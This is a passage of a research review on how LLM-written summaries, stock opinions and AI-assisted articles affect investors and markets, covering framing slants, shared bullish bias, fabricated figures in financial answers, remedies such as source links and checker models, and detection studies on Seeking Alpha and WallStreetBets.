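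The decision flips suggest that the disagreement also arises because the direction of the slant depends on the model. Lee and colleagues found that some summarizing models made verdicts more bearish and others made them more bullish. When two models summarized the same document, their summaries led to different verdicts about a quarter of the time. The evidence doesn't show that AI summaries are too positive in general. Investors could correct for a known positive slant, but they usually can't tell which model a vendor uses or which way that model slants its summaries.

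Kim and colleagues also found that the tone of the summaries explained price reactions better than the tone of the sources did. For earnings calls, their strictest model explained 14.1% of the variation in two-day abnormal returns using the summary's tone, and 7.3% using the source's. This seems hard to reconcile with summaries changing a quarter or more of verdicts.

If both results hold, timing may partly explain why they differ. Investors' first reaction to an announcement is probably mostly to the headline, which a summary makes easier to find. Caveats about the outlook may take longer to affect the price, much as the strategic outlook in Lv's analyst reports mattered more over a year than over three days. Length probably matters too, since Kim and colleagues' summaries kept roughly 20% to 30% of the text, several times as much as Lee and colleagues' did. Kim and colleagues may also count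 as noise some of what Lee and colleagues count as context, such as precautionary statements.

Attempts to correct tone can introduce a new slant. One of the 18 remedies that Alessa and colleagues tested makes a model less likely to choose words associated with negative sentiment. This may be harmless in a headphone review, but it could suppress a warning in an investor narrative.

### The models' own opinions

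Investors also ask LLMs for opinions on stocks, and any leaning in the model can affect the answer. In *Your AI, Not Your View*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for such leanings in six models, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Scout. They used another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to invent arguments for buying and selling each of 427 well-known US stocks, with every argument implying a 5% price move. They then gave the six models equal numbers of arguments on each side and made them choose to buy or sell. Since the arguments cancelled out, a consistent choice should reflect what the model had absorbed in training.

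Each model chose to buy or sell each stock ten times, with the arguments in a different order each time. The preference score is the absolute difference between the number of buys and sells, divided by ten. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 0.86 on the largest quarter of companies and 0.67 on the smallest. GPT-4.1's averages were nearly equal, at 0.43 and 0.40. The gaps between size groups were statistically significant for four of the six models.

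A model that chooses to buy eight times out of ten scores 0.6, and so does one that chooses to sell eight times out of ten. The scores therefore show that models made more consistent choices about large companies, which isn't surprising because their training data contains more about them. They don't show that the models preferred to buy those companies, so they don't support the researchers' conclusion, repeated by Kong and colleagues, that most models prefer large companies.

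On investment style, the results for all the models did lean the same way. The researchers compared momentum arguments, which expect recent winners to keep winning, with contrarian ones, which expect a reversal. All six models chose the contrarian argument more often, and the difference was significant for four. A model with this bias might too readily write that a falling stock will recover, though the experiment didn't test written reports.

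The researchers then tested whether opposing arguments could reverse the models' preferences. When the prompt contained only arguments against their earlier preference, all six models reversed it almost every time. Reversals became much rarer when the prompt also contained some supporting arguments, even though the opposing arguments were always in the majority. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Scout, which had the firmest preferences, were among the hardest to move. In a separate test with equal numbers of arguments on each side, the opposing ones implied a 15% move and the supporting ones 5%, but most models still reversed less than 60% of the time.

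Lee and colleagues call this confirmation bias. Some of it could be reasonable, since an analyst who knows a company well shouldn't change a recommendation because of one extra argument, but ignoring an argument three times as strong is harder to defend. The bigger problem is that the experiment may not apply to current models. As the researchers point out, a model that reasons step by step can work out the answer by comparing the percentages, so its choice would reflect arithmetic more than any leaning. The invented arguments are also much tidier than real evidence about a company.

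### Do different models lean the same way?

If models are biased in different directions, their errors partly cancel out across the market, and an investor can get some protection by consulting more than one. A shared bias would remove that protection and could also lead trading agents to herd.

*Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) collected daily calls from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks, mostly technology companies, from February to November 2026. On 189 occasions, all three models each gave a Buy or Sell call on the same stock on the same day. In calm markets, 97.0% of these were unanimous Buys, compared with 95.6% after a month in which the Nasdaq-100 index had fallen.

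A majority vote among several models improves accuracy only if they make different mistakes. Zhang put the average correlation between the three models' errors, *ρ*, at 0.96. The formula 3 / (1 + 2*ρ*) then gives an effective number of 1.03 independent voters, so asking three models was about as good as asking one. Three independent models with the same average accuracy would have produced a correct majority 64.9% of the time, but the actual majority was right 59.9% of the time.

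Zhang also shows mathematically that as a shared bullish bias grows, all the models eventually output Buy whatever the news, and an investor learns nothing from their agreement except how often stocks rise. In Zhang's data, unanimous Buys were right 61.9% of the time in calm markets, when 53.2% of all the stock returns were positive. The agreement was therefore somewhat informative, but Zhang didn't adjust the gap for the extra market risk in these stocks.

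The 97% figure overstates how much the models agree, because Zhang's analysis leaves out Hold recommendations. The 189 occasions it counts, when every model said Buy or Sell, were nearly all unanimous Buys, so they can include very few of DeepSeek's 205 Sells (27.5% of its calls). Most of those Sells must have come on days when at least one other model gave no Buy or Sell call, and the analysis doesn't count a Sell and a Hold as a disagreement. The error correlation adds little to the evidence of agreement, since two models that both say Buy on the same stock are automatically right or wrong together.

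The models were also not unusually bullish by human standards. Only 1.8% of Claude's calls and 8.5% of Gemini's were Sells, but so were just 0.4% of Zhang's own calls on the same stocks. Excluding Holds, about 8% of the analyst ratings that Butters counted in June 2026 were Sells. By that comparison, Claude was more bullish than Wall Street, Gemini was about the same and DeepSeek was much less bullish. The comparison is rough because the stocks and dates differ, but it fits the idea that models pick up some of their optimism from what people write.

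Most models also lean the same way in tests outside investing. *OptimismBench* (2026) measured whether 16 models favour positive over negative outcomes when they estimate probabilities. Fourteen leaned optimistic, and only Anthropic's frontier models leaned pessimistic. But Anthropic's Claude gave a smaller share of Sells than the other two models in Zhang's records, so a model's general optimism may not reliably predict its views on stocks.

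*OptimismBench* also compared models before and after alignment, the later training that shapes how a model responds to people. Alignment reduced the bias in all five pairs of Qwen models and made all four pairs of Llama models more optimistic. Developers' choices can therefore affect a model's optimism, even if they don't intend to. Optimism can also be adjusted directly. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) strengthened or weakened an internal feature associated with positive sentiment while a model predicted stock returns from Reuters headlines. The prompt stayed the same, so someone inspecting only the prompt would not notice the change.

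### Experiments with human readers

When a model acts as judge, a decision flip is a change in its output after it reads another model's text, which does not show that the text would sway investors. Human investors may know the company, distrust the summary or skim past the sentence that changed the model's verdict. They may also be easier to sway than a model, particularly if they never open the source.

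In the best-known experiment with people, Alessa and colleagues compared how 70 participants responded to product reviews and to LLM summaries of them, according to ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy*. Those who read a summary said they would buy the product 84% of the time, against 52% for those who read the original review. The gap is 32 percentage points, or a relative increase of 62%, although UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes it as customers being 32% more likely to buy.

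The university attributes the effect to positive framing, but a short, clear text might also be more persuasive than a rambling one with the same tone. Participants in the experiment also weren't spending their savings. The gap is still large enough to take seriously. *First Impressions* (2026) has a design that could help separate the possible causes. Its participants see product descriptions, reviews and AI summaries in stages, and some summaries conflict with the reviews.

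There is some evidence that tone also affects how people value companies. Kim and colleagues describe an online experiment with an older program that summarizes earnings releases by copying key sentences. Its summaries were more neutral than the originals and led participants to value the company less highly. The lower valuations could be an improvement if the releases were too positive.

*Beyond Turing Test* (2024) comes closer to the way investors use LLMs. Participants read an objective summary of an earnings call and made an investment decision. They then read a subjective analysis of the same call and could revise their decision. Analysis written by GPT-4 swayed both amateurs and finance professionals. This doesn't show that accidental framing in a summary has the same effect, because the analysis was openly an argument. The revised decisions also weren't necessarily worse.

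The strongest evidence from real investors is about what they pay attention to. In the field experiment in *Enhancing Investor Engagement with AI-Summarized Disclosures* (2025), some companies' investors received an AI summary of the annual report during a virtual conference call. These companies got 46% more questions than the control group. More of the questions came from less experienced investors, and managers gave longer and more detailed answers. This looks like a benefit, but the questions also followed the topics in the summaries more closely. If the summary of the toolmaker's report had left out the acquisition, fewer investors would probably have asked about it.

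Summaries and chatbots may also affect how much investors trust their own judgment. *Reading Is Not Using* (2026) cites an experiment by Croom in which an AI assistant raised investors' confidence that they had an information advantage more than it improved their judgment. An overconfident investor has less reason to open the filing, which would contain the context missing from the summary.

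## Tests of fabricated and wrong figures in financial text

Wrong figures are easier to count than framing bias because a researcher can check each figure against the filing. Error rates depend heavily on the task. For example, a model that copies figures well may still be poor at comparing two companies.

### Kinds of error

The examples below use the toolmaker, whose revenue was $412 million in the second quarter, $394 million in the first and $400 million a year earlier.

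| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Invented number | The note gives an order backlog of $310 million, but the company publishes no backlog. |
| Wrong period | The note gives second-quarter revenue as $394 million. |
| Wrong unit | The note gives revenue as $412 billion. |
| Wrong company | The note gives a rival's profit margin as the toolmaker's. |
| Bad arithmetic | The note puts growth at 12% because revenue rose by $12 million. |
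| Invented cause | The note credits higher prices for the growth, though managers never mentioned prices. |
| Dropped qualifier | The note gives the interest rate on a loan as 2.25%, when the rate is a benchmark plus 2.25%. |

The loan example is adapted from *Neuro-Symbolic Financial Reasoning via Deterministic Fact Ledgers and Adversarial Low-Latency Hallucination Detector* (Agand, 2026). Software that only matches numbers will miss an invented cause or a dropped qualifier, because every digit can still be correct.

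One mistake often leads to another. *Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that invented a company's ratios of current assets to current liabilities and so reported the opposite of the real trend. Another model found the right revenue shares, 70% for 2022 and 65% for 2023, but swapped the years, so it reported a rise instead of a fall. A third credited Cadiz, a company whose cash position had deteriorated, with another company's improved liquidity and the financing behind it.

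*Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) sorts the confident errors of three small open models on questions about company filings. An error counted as confident if the model kept giving the same wrong answer in eight repeat runs. Calculation errors made up 38% to 53% of these, depending on the model, and reading the wrong item or period made up 27% to 38%. Wrong signs accounted for 11% or 12%, and wrong units for only 3% or 4%. The scoring counted many answers that were off by a factor of a hundred or a thousand as correct, so the study probably undercounts unit errors.

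### Why models make errors with the filing in front of them

An LLM predicts figures instead of looking them up. Its predictions depend on both the filing in the prompt and patterns learned in training, and the patterns can have more influence than the filing.

Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, trained a small general model, Mistral 7B, on about 1,000 examples of financial writing, then had the original and trained models summarize 240 passages. Half of the passages contained no absolute amounts, so any sum of money in those summaries had to be invented. The original model gave one in 0.8% of these summaries, and the trained model in 96.7%. The trained model had learned stock phrases. Across all 240 passages, 97% of its summaries contained "operating cash flow of USD", and 37% contained "USD 3.3 billion".

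More training on financial questions and calculations made this worse, raising the share of all summaries that the researchers' currency check flagged from 82.5% to 90.8% (the abstract gives 98%, but the tables don't support it). Calculation exercises improved the model's arithmetic but evidently didn't teach it when to leave a number out. A version trained only on these exercises got within 1% of the right answer on 32% of calculation questions, compared with none for the original model.

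Li and Liu also argue that strict checks underestimate the danger. A check that looks only for amounts with a currency would miss an invented "3.3 billion" or "growth of 11%", and one of their trained models did replace growth of 142% with figures between 11% and 14%. But their results don't fit this argument well, because the currency check flagged 90.8% of the worst model's summaries, while the check for amounts without a currency flagged only 45.8%. Anyone running the strict check would have rejected these models. The check also flagged amounts that the original model had copied correctly from real filings, so its rates are too high where the source contains figures.

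The training set was small and synthetic, so the experiment shows that crude financial training can ruin a model's restraint, but not that all financial training does.

The layout of a filing also causes errors. Last year's column sits beside this year's, several rows have similar names, and the words "in millions" may appear only once, at the top of a table. Long filings often don't fit in a prompt, so many systems first search for relevant passages, usually by similarity of meaning. Agand points out that this search can return "net sales" for a question about "net income", because the two terms occur in similar contexts. The model may then accurately copy the wrong figure. A model without a calculator also has to predict the results of calculations as text.

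### From lookup to calculation

In *FAITH*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) measured how accuracy changes with difficulty. They hid numbers in the management discussions of annual reports and asked 16 models to restore them from the tables and nearby sentences. The main test used 2,406 numbers from 453 companies in the S&P 500, and a pilot used 300 numbers from nine companies.

The pilot is the better guide to difficulty because financial experts sorted its numbers into levels. In the main test, the researchers relied on the models' own descriptions of how they had reached the answer. Some of those results also don't add up: Claude Sonnet 4's scores on the four levels average about 93%, but its overall score is 95.6%. The pilot's results are consistent:

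| Task | Numbers tested | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up one cell | 212 | 96.7% | 96.2% | 93.9% |
| Compare one measure across periods or categories | 58 | 91.4% | 93.1% | 87.9% |
| Combine two measures | 22 | 95.5% | 81.8% | 72.7% |
| Combine three or more measures, or several steps | 8 | 75.0% | 37.5% | 37.5% |

Accuracy falls with difficulty, but the bottom row covers only eight numbers, so a single answer changes the score by 12.5 points. In the main test, Claude Sonnet 4 got eight of the ten hardest numbers right. *FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) overstates the fall when it cites the study as showing that top models drop from 95.6% on simple lookups to near zero on the hardest calculations. The 95.6% is Claude Sonnet 4's overall score, and only weaker models came close to zero.

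In one of the harder questions, the models had to work out what a fund paid for 90% of a venture that bought a shopping centre for $62.1 million. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 took 90% of the purchase price and answered $55.9 million. The correct figure was $20.2 million, because a mortgage covered most of the price. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro used the mortgage data in the table. The wrong answer is nearly three times the correct one, but a hurried reviewer might accept the calculation behind it.

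Weaker models often made the simpler mistake of omitting a figure's scale, such as giving "$150" for "$150 million". Zhang and colleagues estimate that correcting this mistake would have raised Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 37.0% to 57.7%.

The researchers kept a number in the main test only if GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all judged that a reader could work it out. In the pilot, the same rule would have dropped 24 of the 300 numbers that experts considered answerable, probably including some of the hardest. It would also have admitted 11 that experts considered unanswerable, so some of the errors made by the best models may be on numbers that can't be worked out. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the scores are now mainly useful as a record of mid-2025.

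### Comparing companies and years

Jiang and colleagues wrote 7,500 questions about filings from 43 companies. A third concerned a single passage, a third compared companies, and a third followed one company over several years. The researchers gave 17 models the right passages and used three LLMs to mark the answers.

GPT-5 with web search was the best general model, with about 43% of its answers fully correct on each kind of question. That sounds worse than it was. The judges had a separate category for answers that were accurate but incomplete, and a large share of GPT-5's answers fell into it. For wrong figures and false claims, the share of answers with factual errors is more relevant:

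| Question | GPT-5: fully correct | GPT-5: factual error | Human experts: fully correct | Human experts: factual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One passage | 43.0% | 15.4% | 92.4% | 0.7% |
| Several companies | 43.6% | 28.6% | 82.7% | 2.5% |
| One company over time | 43.5% | 23.7% | 85.9% | 1.6% |

GPT-5 made factual errors more than ten times as often as the experts did. Its error rate nearly doubled when it had to compare companies, even though it had the relevant text. An LLM wrote the questions and reference answers, and people reviewed them, so the standard for a complete answer may be somewhat artificial. That could explain part of the gap in fully correct answers, but it's less likely to explain the gap in errors.

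Fin-R1, a model trained for finance, scored highest on single passages, with 57.5% fully correct, but only 3.3% on comparisons between companies. Testing it only on short extracts would have given a buyer a very misleading impression of its accuracy.

In a smaller test, the models had to work from passages found by search software. GPT-5's best scores fell to 26.2% on single passages, 10.8% on comparisons and 18.8% on questions over time. Jiang and colleagues attribute most of the decline to the search, which often returned none of the passages needed. A vendor that upgraded to a much better model could therefore still get wrong figures if it kept the same poor search.

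### Can models catch planted errors?

Panda tested whether LLMs can find errors in a company's accounts. The models were given 43 clean sets of financial statements and 62 sets with one altered number each, and had to judge whether each set was numerically consistent.

Seven of the 14 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, reported an error in every set. They caught all the planted errors, but their verdicts were no use for telling sets with errors from clean ones. Two others wrongly reported errors in 41 of the 43 clean sets. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, was the only one to classify all 105 sets correctly.

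Part of that success came from a flaw in the test. Some altered numbers had telltale decimals, such as $534.66 million in a statement that otherwise used whole millions. After Panda rounded them, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 79% of the errors, still with no false alarms. An ordinary program that checked 15 accounting rules caught 52% of the unrounded errors, also with no false alarms.

The instructions probably contributed a lot to the false alarms. The prompt listed sums for the models to check, but the statements left out many smaller items. For example, GPT-4.1 added up Cisco's cash, receivables and inventory, got $18.2 billion, and reported a conflict with total current assets of $35.0 billion. The addition was correct, and the difference was current assets that the statement didn't list. Of GPT-4.1's 41 false alarms, 39 were real but harmless differences of this kind. The results are therefore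 poor evidence that newer models know less accounting. They suggest that a model told to look for errors will often report some even when there are none, which matters to anyone who wants to use one as a reviewer.

### Forecasts and stock scores

A model's forecast depends on which figures it picks out and how it uses them, though nobody can check the forecast itself against a filing. In *The Promise and Peril of Generative AI* (2023, revised October 2025), Li, Shen and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo 7,114 earnings press releases with their financial statements. The model had to choose three important sentences and three financial measures, then forecast the next year's earnings per share.

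The model's forecasts were more accurate when it chose the measures that analysts emphasize. An increase of one standard deviation in this overlap was associated with a 16.8% lower forecast error. The model came close to the analysts' accuracy when the overlap was high and fell short otherwise. It also tended to pick negative sentences, and its forecasts were less accurate when it did. These are correlations, and companies with clear accounts may simply be easier to forecast.

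The model also gave a confidence score, which was higher when its choice of sentences and measures was better. Its forecasts got worse for press releases published after its training data ended, but its confidence didn't systematically fall. Investors mostly ask about new results, so they would usually get the less accurate forecasts without any warning.

*Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, 2026) reports a live test of four chatbots by two researchers at Spain's securities regulator, the CNMV. Every month from April 2025 to January 2026, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity to score the 35 stocks in Spain's Ibex 35 index on how likely each was to beat the index that month. The researchers recorded the scores in advance, so the chatbots couldn't have learned the outcomes in training.

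The researchers tried a simple question, a structured prompt that specified measures and weights, and a dialogue in which a person corrected the chatbot's mistakes. Their classification of reasoning failures includes financial misconceptions, carryover errors (presumably mistakes in one step that cause errors in later ones), and reliance on outdated or hallucinated information.

The structured prompt gave the chatbot many chances to make such errors. It called for 12 measures for each of 35 stocks, 420 in all, which the chatbot then had to put on a common scale relative to the rest of the index, so one wrong price-to-earnings ratio could also shift other companies' scores.

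Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk found that the chatbots could beat the market when people guided and corrected them, and that supplying official filings made their predictions more accurate. But ten monthly portfolios from one index are a small sample, and the results of the corrected dialogues partly reflect the skill of the person correcting them. The dialogues could also continue after the month's first trading day, and although the researchers limited them to earlier information, a person who has already seen some of the month's prices may find it hard to ignore them.

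### Small error rates in long reports

If each figure has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a report with 200 figures has about a 13% chance (0.99<sup>200</sup>) of being error-free, by the formula applied earlier to Luo and colleagues' memos. The average report would contain two errors. For a 95% chance of an error-free report, the error rate per figure would have to be about 1 in 3,900. At a 1% error rate, the 420 measures in the CNMV researchers' structured prompt would have about a 1.5% chance of all being right.

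Real errors aren't independent. Misreading the unit of one table might make 20 figures wrong. If that happened in one report out of ten and there were no other errors, the average error rate would still be 1%, but 90% of reports would be clean. The formula therefore tends to overstate how many reports contain an error and understate how many errors the worst reports contain.

Benchmark scores are also a poor substitute for *p* in the formula, because researchers choose questions hard enough to separate models, while a real report includes many easy figures. Tests of finished documents avoid this problem. Luo and colleagues found that about four in ten investment memos contained at least one refuted claim, which is a better guide to complete reports than any of the question-and-answer scores above.

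### What the remedies achieve

Source links let a reviewer go from a figure to the passage it came from. Agand tested a system from the developer's own lab that uses a strict version. It accepts a fact from a filing's text only if software can match it to a quotation from the source. This filter rejected 754 of 2,541 proposed facts (29.7%), and some of the rejected facts may have been correct. The experiments don't isolate the filter's effect on the accuracy of the final answers.

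A link also can't show that the figure is for the right year or measure. If the toolmaker note gives first-quarter revenue as second-quarter revenue, the link will still lead to a real figure of $394 million. A citation may also not support the claim at all, as Haque and colleagues found for at least 11% of claims by the research agents they tested.

In **calculation by code**, the model writes a short program for ordinary software to run instead of doing the arithmetic itself. Agand compared the two approaches using the same search method. Code reduced the share of answers containing an unsupported number from 4.1% to 1.8%, but the share of correct answers rose only from 39.2% to 40.4%. The percentages imply a sample of 171 questions, so four fewer answers contained an unsupported number and two more were correct. Nearly half of the programs failed to run at the first attempt.

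Adding a better search raised the share of correct answers to 49.1%, counting only exact matches, and cut unsupported numbers to 1.2%. Code can prevent division errors, but it can't supply figures missing from the search results.

A second model can check the first one's work. Agand trained a small model that caught 83.6% of naturally occurring errors but also flagged 18.5% of sound answers. If those rates applied to a report with 198 correct figures and two wrong ones, the checker would catch 1.7 errors on average and raise about 37 false alarms. A reviewer would have to check about 38 figures instead of 200, but may stop taking the alarms seriously because most would be false.

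The checker beat larger general models on a small set of planted errors. It succeeded on 91.3% of pairs containing one sound and one altered answer, compared with 80.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The checker had an advantage because its training data included the same types of error.

A check that takes less work is to ask a model the same question several times. If its answers differ, it may be guessing. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of this idea and others by researchers at the bank BNY, using synthetic financial texts. In 99% of the cases where a model hallucinated in a summary, its repeated answers were all grouped as having the same meaning. When that happens, the standard version of the method gives no warning.

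This may be partly because the method compares whole responses when it groups answers, so it could treat two summaries as equivalent when they differ by one figure. A finer measure of similarity did better with GPT-5.4, scoring 0.750 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But with GPT-4.1 mini it scored 0.468, slightly worse than chance.

Wang trained a simple classifier to predict a model's errors from its activations, the numbers it computes internally while writing an answer. One of the models, Qwen3-8B, got about 30% of the questions wrong. If reviewers could check only 20% of its answers, the ones the classifier ranked most likely to be wrong would have included 45% of the errors. Selecting answers by asking the model whether each was true would have included 37%, and selecting at random 20%.

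That is a useful improvement, but it leaves 55% of the errors, so about 17% of all answers would be wrong and unreviewed. When Wang trained the classifier on one set of financial questions and tested it on another, it usually did worse than the model's ordinary confidence signals. Wang tested only models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. The method also needs access to the model's activations, so an analyst who uses a commercial model through a vendor can't apply it unless the developer builds it in.

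## What AI-assisted articles and analyst reports did to markets

Several research teams have matched articles and analyst reports to trading data to see how markets behaved when a language model had helped write the text. They first had to identify which texts involved AI, then separate AI's effect from everything else affecting the stock.

### Identifying AI text

Most research on investing websites relies on commercial AI detectors such as GPTZero. Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues explain in *AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance* (2025) that GPTZero measures how predictable the wording is and classifies each sentence with a separate model. It also checks the text against a large archive to avoid flagging famous quotations or legal boilerplate. It then gives the probabilities that the text is AI-only, human-only or mixed. The paper's AI score is the sum of the AI-only and mixed probabilities,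 so a text with probabilities of 0.58 for AI-only, 0.02 for mixed and 0.40 for human-only scores 0.60.

Hirshleifer and colleagues cite an evaluation by Jabarian and Imas (2025), who ran several detectors on 1,992 passages, including news, reviews and résumés. On medium and long passages, GPTZero wrongly flagged at most 1% of human texts and missed at most 5% of AI texts. Hirshleifer and colleagues also tested GPTZero on 1,000 investing posts from before ChatGPT and on imitations that several LLMs had written from news stories, and it classified 98% correctly. But the imitations came straight from a model, so this test is weak evidence of how well GPTZero detects AI drafts that a person has rewritten.

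False alarms make up a larger share of a detector's flags when AI text is rare. At the worst error rates above, a detector run on 10,000 articles, 13.5% of them by AI, would catch about 1,283 AI articles and wrongly flag 87 human ones, so 6% of its flags would be wrong. If only 2% were by AI, it would catch 190 and wrongly flag 98, so a third of its flags would be wrong. The real false-alarm rate on investing posts is probably lower, because GPTZero flagged almost nothing published before ChatGPT came out on the two websites that Hirshleifer and colleagues studied.

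Random detector errors tend to hide differences between AI and human articles by making the two groups look more alike than they are. A detector that mistook dull human writing for AI would be a worse problem, because researchers would then be comparing dull articles with lively ones. There is some evidence against this, since the share of articles flagged as AI on the investing website Seeking Alpha fell from 13.7% in late 2023 to about 3% after the site prohibited AI-written articles. Some authors may have kept using AI and edited its text more heavily, so the true share could be higher than 3%.

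AI use is harder to detect in short messages. Hirshleifer and colleagues collected 969,747 posts and comments from WallStreetBets, a stock-trading forum on Reddit, and kept the 64,848 (about 7%) that had more than 50 words and mentioned a single stock. These averaged 114 words, compared with 1,454 for Seeking Alpha articles, so the WallStreetBets results depend on less reliable detection.

### Separating AI's effect from the news

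Researchers often estimate AI's effect with a method called difference-in-differences. They measure the change in a group that gained or lost access to AI, then subtract the change over the same period in a similar group that didn't. For example, the cost of trading Italian shares might rise from 0.50% to 0.60% of the price during a ban on ChatGPT, while the cost for similar shares elsewhere in Europe rises from 0.50% to 0.54%. The estimated effect of the ban would then be an increase of 0.06 percentage points.

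The method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the ban. This is more plausible when the change comes from a sudden ban or a technical failure, because nobody chose the date with those shares in mind. But an author's decision to use AI for an article may depend on the company, the deadline or the author's ability, and each of those could also affect the market's response. Most findings about individual articles are therefore associations.

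### Seeking Alpha: more articles, weaker reactions

Seeking Alpha pays its contributors for stock analysis, and its editors review every article before publication. Bradshaw, Ma, Yost and Zou (2026) studied about 76,000 of its articles using two AI detectors, GPTZero and Originality.ai. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The AI Content Problem*, they found that the AI share rose from about 1.6% to a peak of 13.5% after ChatGPT's launch, then fell steeply once Seeking Alpha began to enforce its restriction on AI. Contributors who adopted AI published 33.1% more articles than those who didn't, but this difference reversed after the restriction.

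Readers responded less to AI articles than to human ones. Trading volume was 15.6% higher in the ten minutes after a human article appeared than in the ten minutes before, but only 8.0% higher for an AI article. AI articles also moved prices less, drew fewer comments and were less likely to become Editor's Picks.

The short window makes it unlikely that earlier news explains the rise in trading. Random detector errors don't explain the gap either. If humans had written 6% of the flagged articles, and those drew the usual response to human articles, the figure for the AI articles would be about 7.5%, so the true gap would be slightly wider.

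Writers' experience may explain part of the market's reaction to AI articles. AI articles by people who had written for the site for at least 18 months drew significantly stronger reactions than those by newcomers who joined just after ChatGPT's launch. Hirshleifer and colleagues found that writers were 22% more likely to use AI when they hadn't covered the company in the past six months. An unknown writer's first article on an unfamiliar company would probably attract less trading even without AI.

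The effect on the market as a whole looks better. During the peak of AI use, the share of companies that Seeking Alpha's contributors covered rose from roughly 40% to 47%, and many of the additions were small companies they had previously neglected. Bradshaw and colleagues estimate that the wider coverage raised liquidity by 5% to 6%, and that prices reflected news faster.

This is plausible because many of these companies would otherwise have had no article at all. The figures for output and volume suggest that the benefit had to come from covering those companies, since an author who replaced 100 human articles with 133 AI ones would set off about a third less trading in total, at the rates above. Older research also supports the link between coverage and liquidity. *The Democratization of Investment Research* (2018) examined companies that lost Seeking Alpha coverage for reasons unrelated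 to their own prospects, and found that their shares became more costly to trade. But in 2023 human editors were still checking the articles, and a wider supply of unchecked ones might not have the same benefit, particularly in small stocks, where a false story can easily move the price.

### Can an ignored article be informative?

Hirshleifer and colleagues appear to reach the opposite conclusion about the quality of AI articles. They studied 57,581 Seeking Alpha articles from December 2022 to December 2024, scored each article's tone by counting positive and negative words, and compared it with the stock's return over the next five trading days. For each standard deviation of extra bullishness, returns were 35 basis points (0.35 percentage points) higher after an AI article than after a human one.

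The 35 points are the gap between the two kinds of article. Bullish human articles were followed by slightly lower returns, about 15 points per standard deviation, so the AI articles themselves account for roughly 20 points. Returns did not reverse significantly over the following five days, which suggests that the articles did more than cause a brief burst of enthusiasm, although ten trading days is a short period in which to look for a reversal.

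The two research teams measure an article's informativeness differently. Bradshaw and colleagues measure how strongly traders react when it appears, while Hirshleifer and colleagues measure returns from the next trading day. Suppose a bullish human article lifts a stock by 0.5% on the day, and the price then falls by 0.15% over the week. A bullish AI article lifts another stock by 0.1% on the day and a further 0.2% over the week. Bradshaw and colleagues would find the human article more informative, while Hirshleifer and colleagues would choose the AI article. Each team would be correct by its own measure, and the simplest explanation would be that investors underreacted to the AI article and slightly overreacted to the human one.

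Alternatively, AI articles may simply restate recent public news more faithfully than human authors, who add their own opinions. Prices often keep moving in the direction of news for some time, so the tone of a plain restatement could predict returns even if the article told investors nothing new. Hirshleifer and colleagues control for past news, but apparently by counting stories, which wouldn't capture whether the news was good or bad.

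The studies agree on most other points. Their estimates of the peak AI share are almost identical, and Hirshleifer and colleagues also found 6% to 7% fewer comments on AI articles. They report signs of better liquidity too, as the bid-ask spread narrowed by about 5.3% of its average over the five days after an AI article. The spread is the gap between the highest price a buyer offers and the lowest a seller accepts, and it widens when dealers fear that the other side knows more than they do. Purchases by retail investors also predicted returns better on days with AI articles, which suggests that those investors were trading on better information, or at least in the right direction.

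These results don't show that every AI article was accurate, because fabricated figures in a small share of them would hardly affect average spreads or returns. But if AI articles had generally misled investors badly, their tone would probably not have predicted returns in the right direction.

### WallStreetBets: AI posts and price jumps

WallStreetBets has more than 13 million subscribers, and posts appear without prior review. Users can be anonymous, and they earn status from other members instead of money. AI use grew more slowly there than on Seeking Alpha but was still rising when the data ended, with a share of about 7% in December 2024. Original posts, with an average AI score of 12.5%, were much more likely to be AI-written than replies.

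On this forum, after retail investors had bought a stock unusually heavily for three days, messages about it had AI scores 44% to 55% higher than the forum's average. AI use had no clear connection with unfamiliar companies or a shortage of news. Comments followed the tone of AI posts two to three times as closely as that of human posts.

Over the five trading days after an AI post, the stock had higher abnormal volume and somewhat higher volatility. The odds of a "lottery-like" price jump were 44% higher. Hirshleifer and colleagues define such a jump as a day when a stock has its highest daily return in 21 trading days and that return ranks in the top tenth of all stocks on the same measure. Human posts had no significant association with these jumps.

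If a stock normally had a 5% chance of a jump in a given week, a 44% increase in the odds would raise that chance to only about 7%. AI posts about a particular stock were also rare, appearing on only 0.18% of the combinations of stock and day in the sample.

A wave of retail buying comes first, then people use AI to write posts about the stock, and then the price jumps. The buying could have caused both the posts and the jump, so it is hard to attribute the jump to the posts. The researchers control for the previous month's return and volatility, and for how many people were posting about the stock, but the controls they list don't include the earlier buying. This is a serious gap because their own results show that such waves of buying predict AI use.

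On Seeking Alpha, the odds of a lottery-like jump were 30.6% lower after human articles and 28.5% lower after AI ones, though the AI result was only marginally significant. Hirshleifer and colleagues attribute the contrast between the websites to their different rules and users. This is a reasonable guess, but the websites also differ in pay, article length and the stocks they cover, and comparing two sites can't show which difference matters. An experiment that introduced editorial review on part of a forum would be much more convincing.

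The researchers have become more careful about claiming causation. An earlier draft, *Social Finance in the Age of AI* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), stated that AI content "enhances price discovery" on Seeking Alpha and that AI posts "amplify noise trading" on WallStreetBets. The latest version (Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes associations instead. It adds that AI-assisted text leans towards analysis and credibility on Seeking Alpha and towards emotion on WallStreetBets, so people seem to use AI to write what their audience rewards.

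### Analysts with FactSet's AI tool

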